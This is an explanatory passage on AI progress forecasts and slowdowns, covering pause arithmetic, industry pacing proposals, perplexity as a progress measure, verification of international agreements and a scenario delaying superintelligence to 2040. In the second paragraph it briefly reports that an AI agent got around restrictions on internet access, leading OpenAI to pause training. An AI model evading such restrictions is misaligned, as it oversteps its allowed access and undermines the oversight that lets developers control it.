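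Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, a reader has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves a company only about 8% behind where it would have been, and it may catch up if its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause.

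A pause would matter more once AI had made research much faster. If a company made as much progress in five weeks as it used to make in a year, a five-week pause would postpone all of that progress. But if only that company paused and a competitor was four months behind, the pause would delay the world's most advanced AI by at most about four months.

Several proposals would cover the whole industry. In September, Dario Amodei argued for pacing the development of the most advanced AI. His later, second essay on the subject sets out five elements for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own, Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* also covers calls by US senators for action on AI and plans for joint guardrails. Independent oversight still depends largely on the companies, although six METR staff members are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic, according to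 Mother Jones.

Any agreement on the pace of AI progress needs a way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity is fairly easy to track, but OpenAI measures it in its base models, before most reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its systems much better at research.

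Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. They also propose tools to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement. They warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except the one it favours, and that slower progress would delay AI's benefits. On 18 November, the AI Futures Project proposed another approach based on reallocating computing power.

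A successful international agreement could change the timing far more than any of the technical inputs discussed above. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments would have to keep to the agreement even as the compute needed to develop a given system fell. If it fell 3-fold a year, a project that needed 100,000 chips in 2030 would need fewer than two in 2040, even if chips did not improve.
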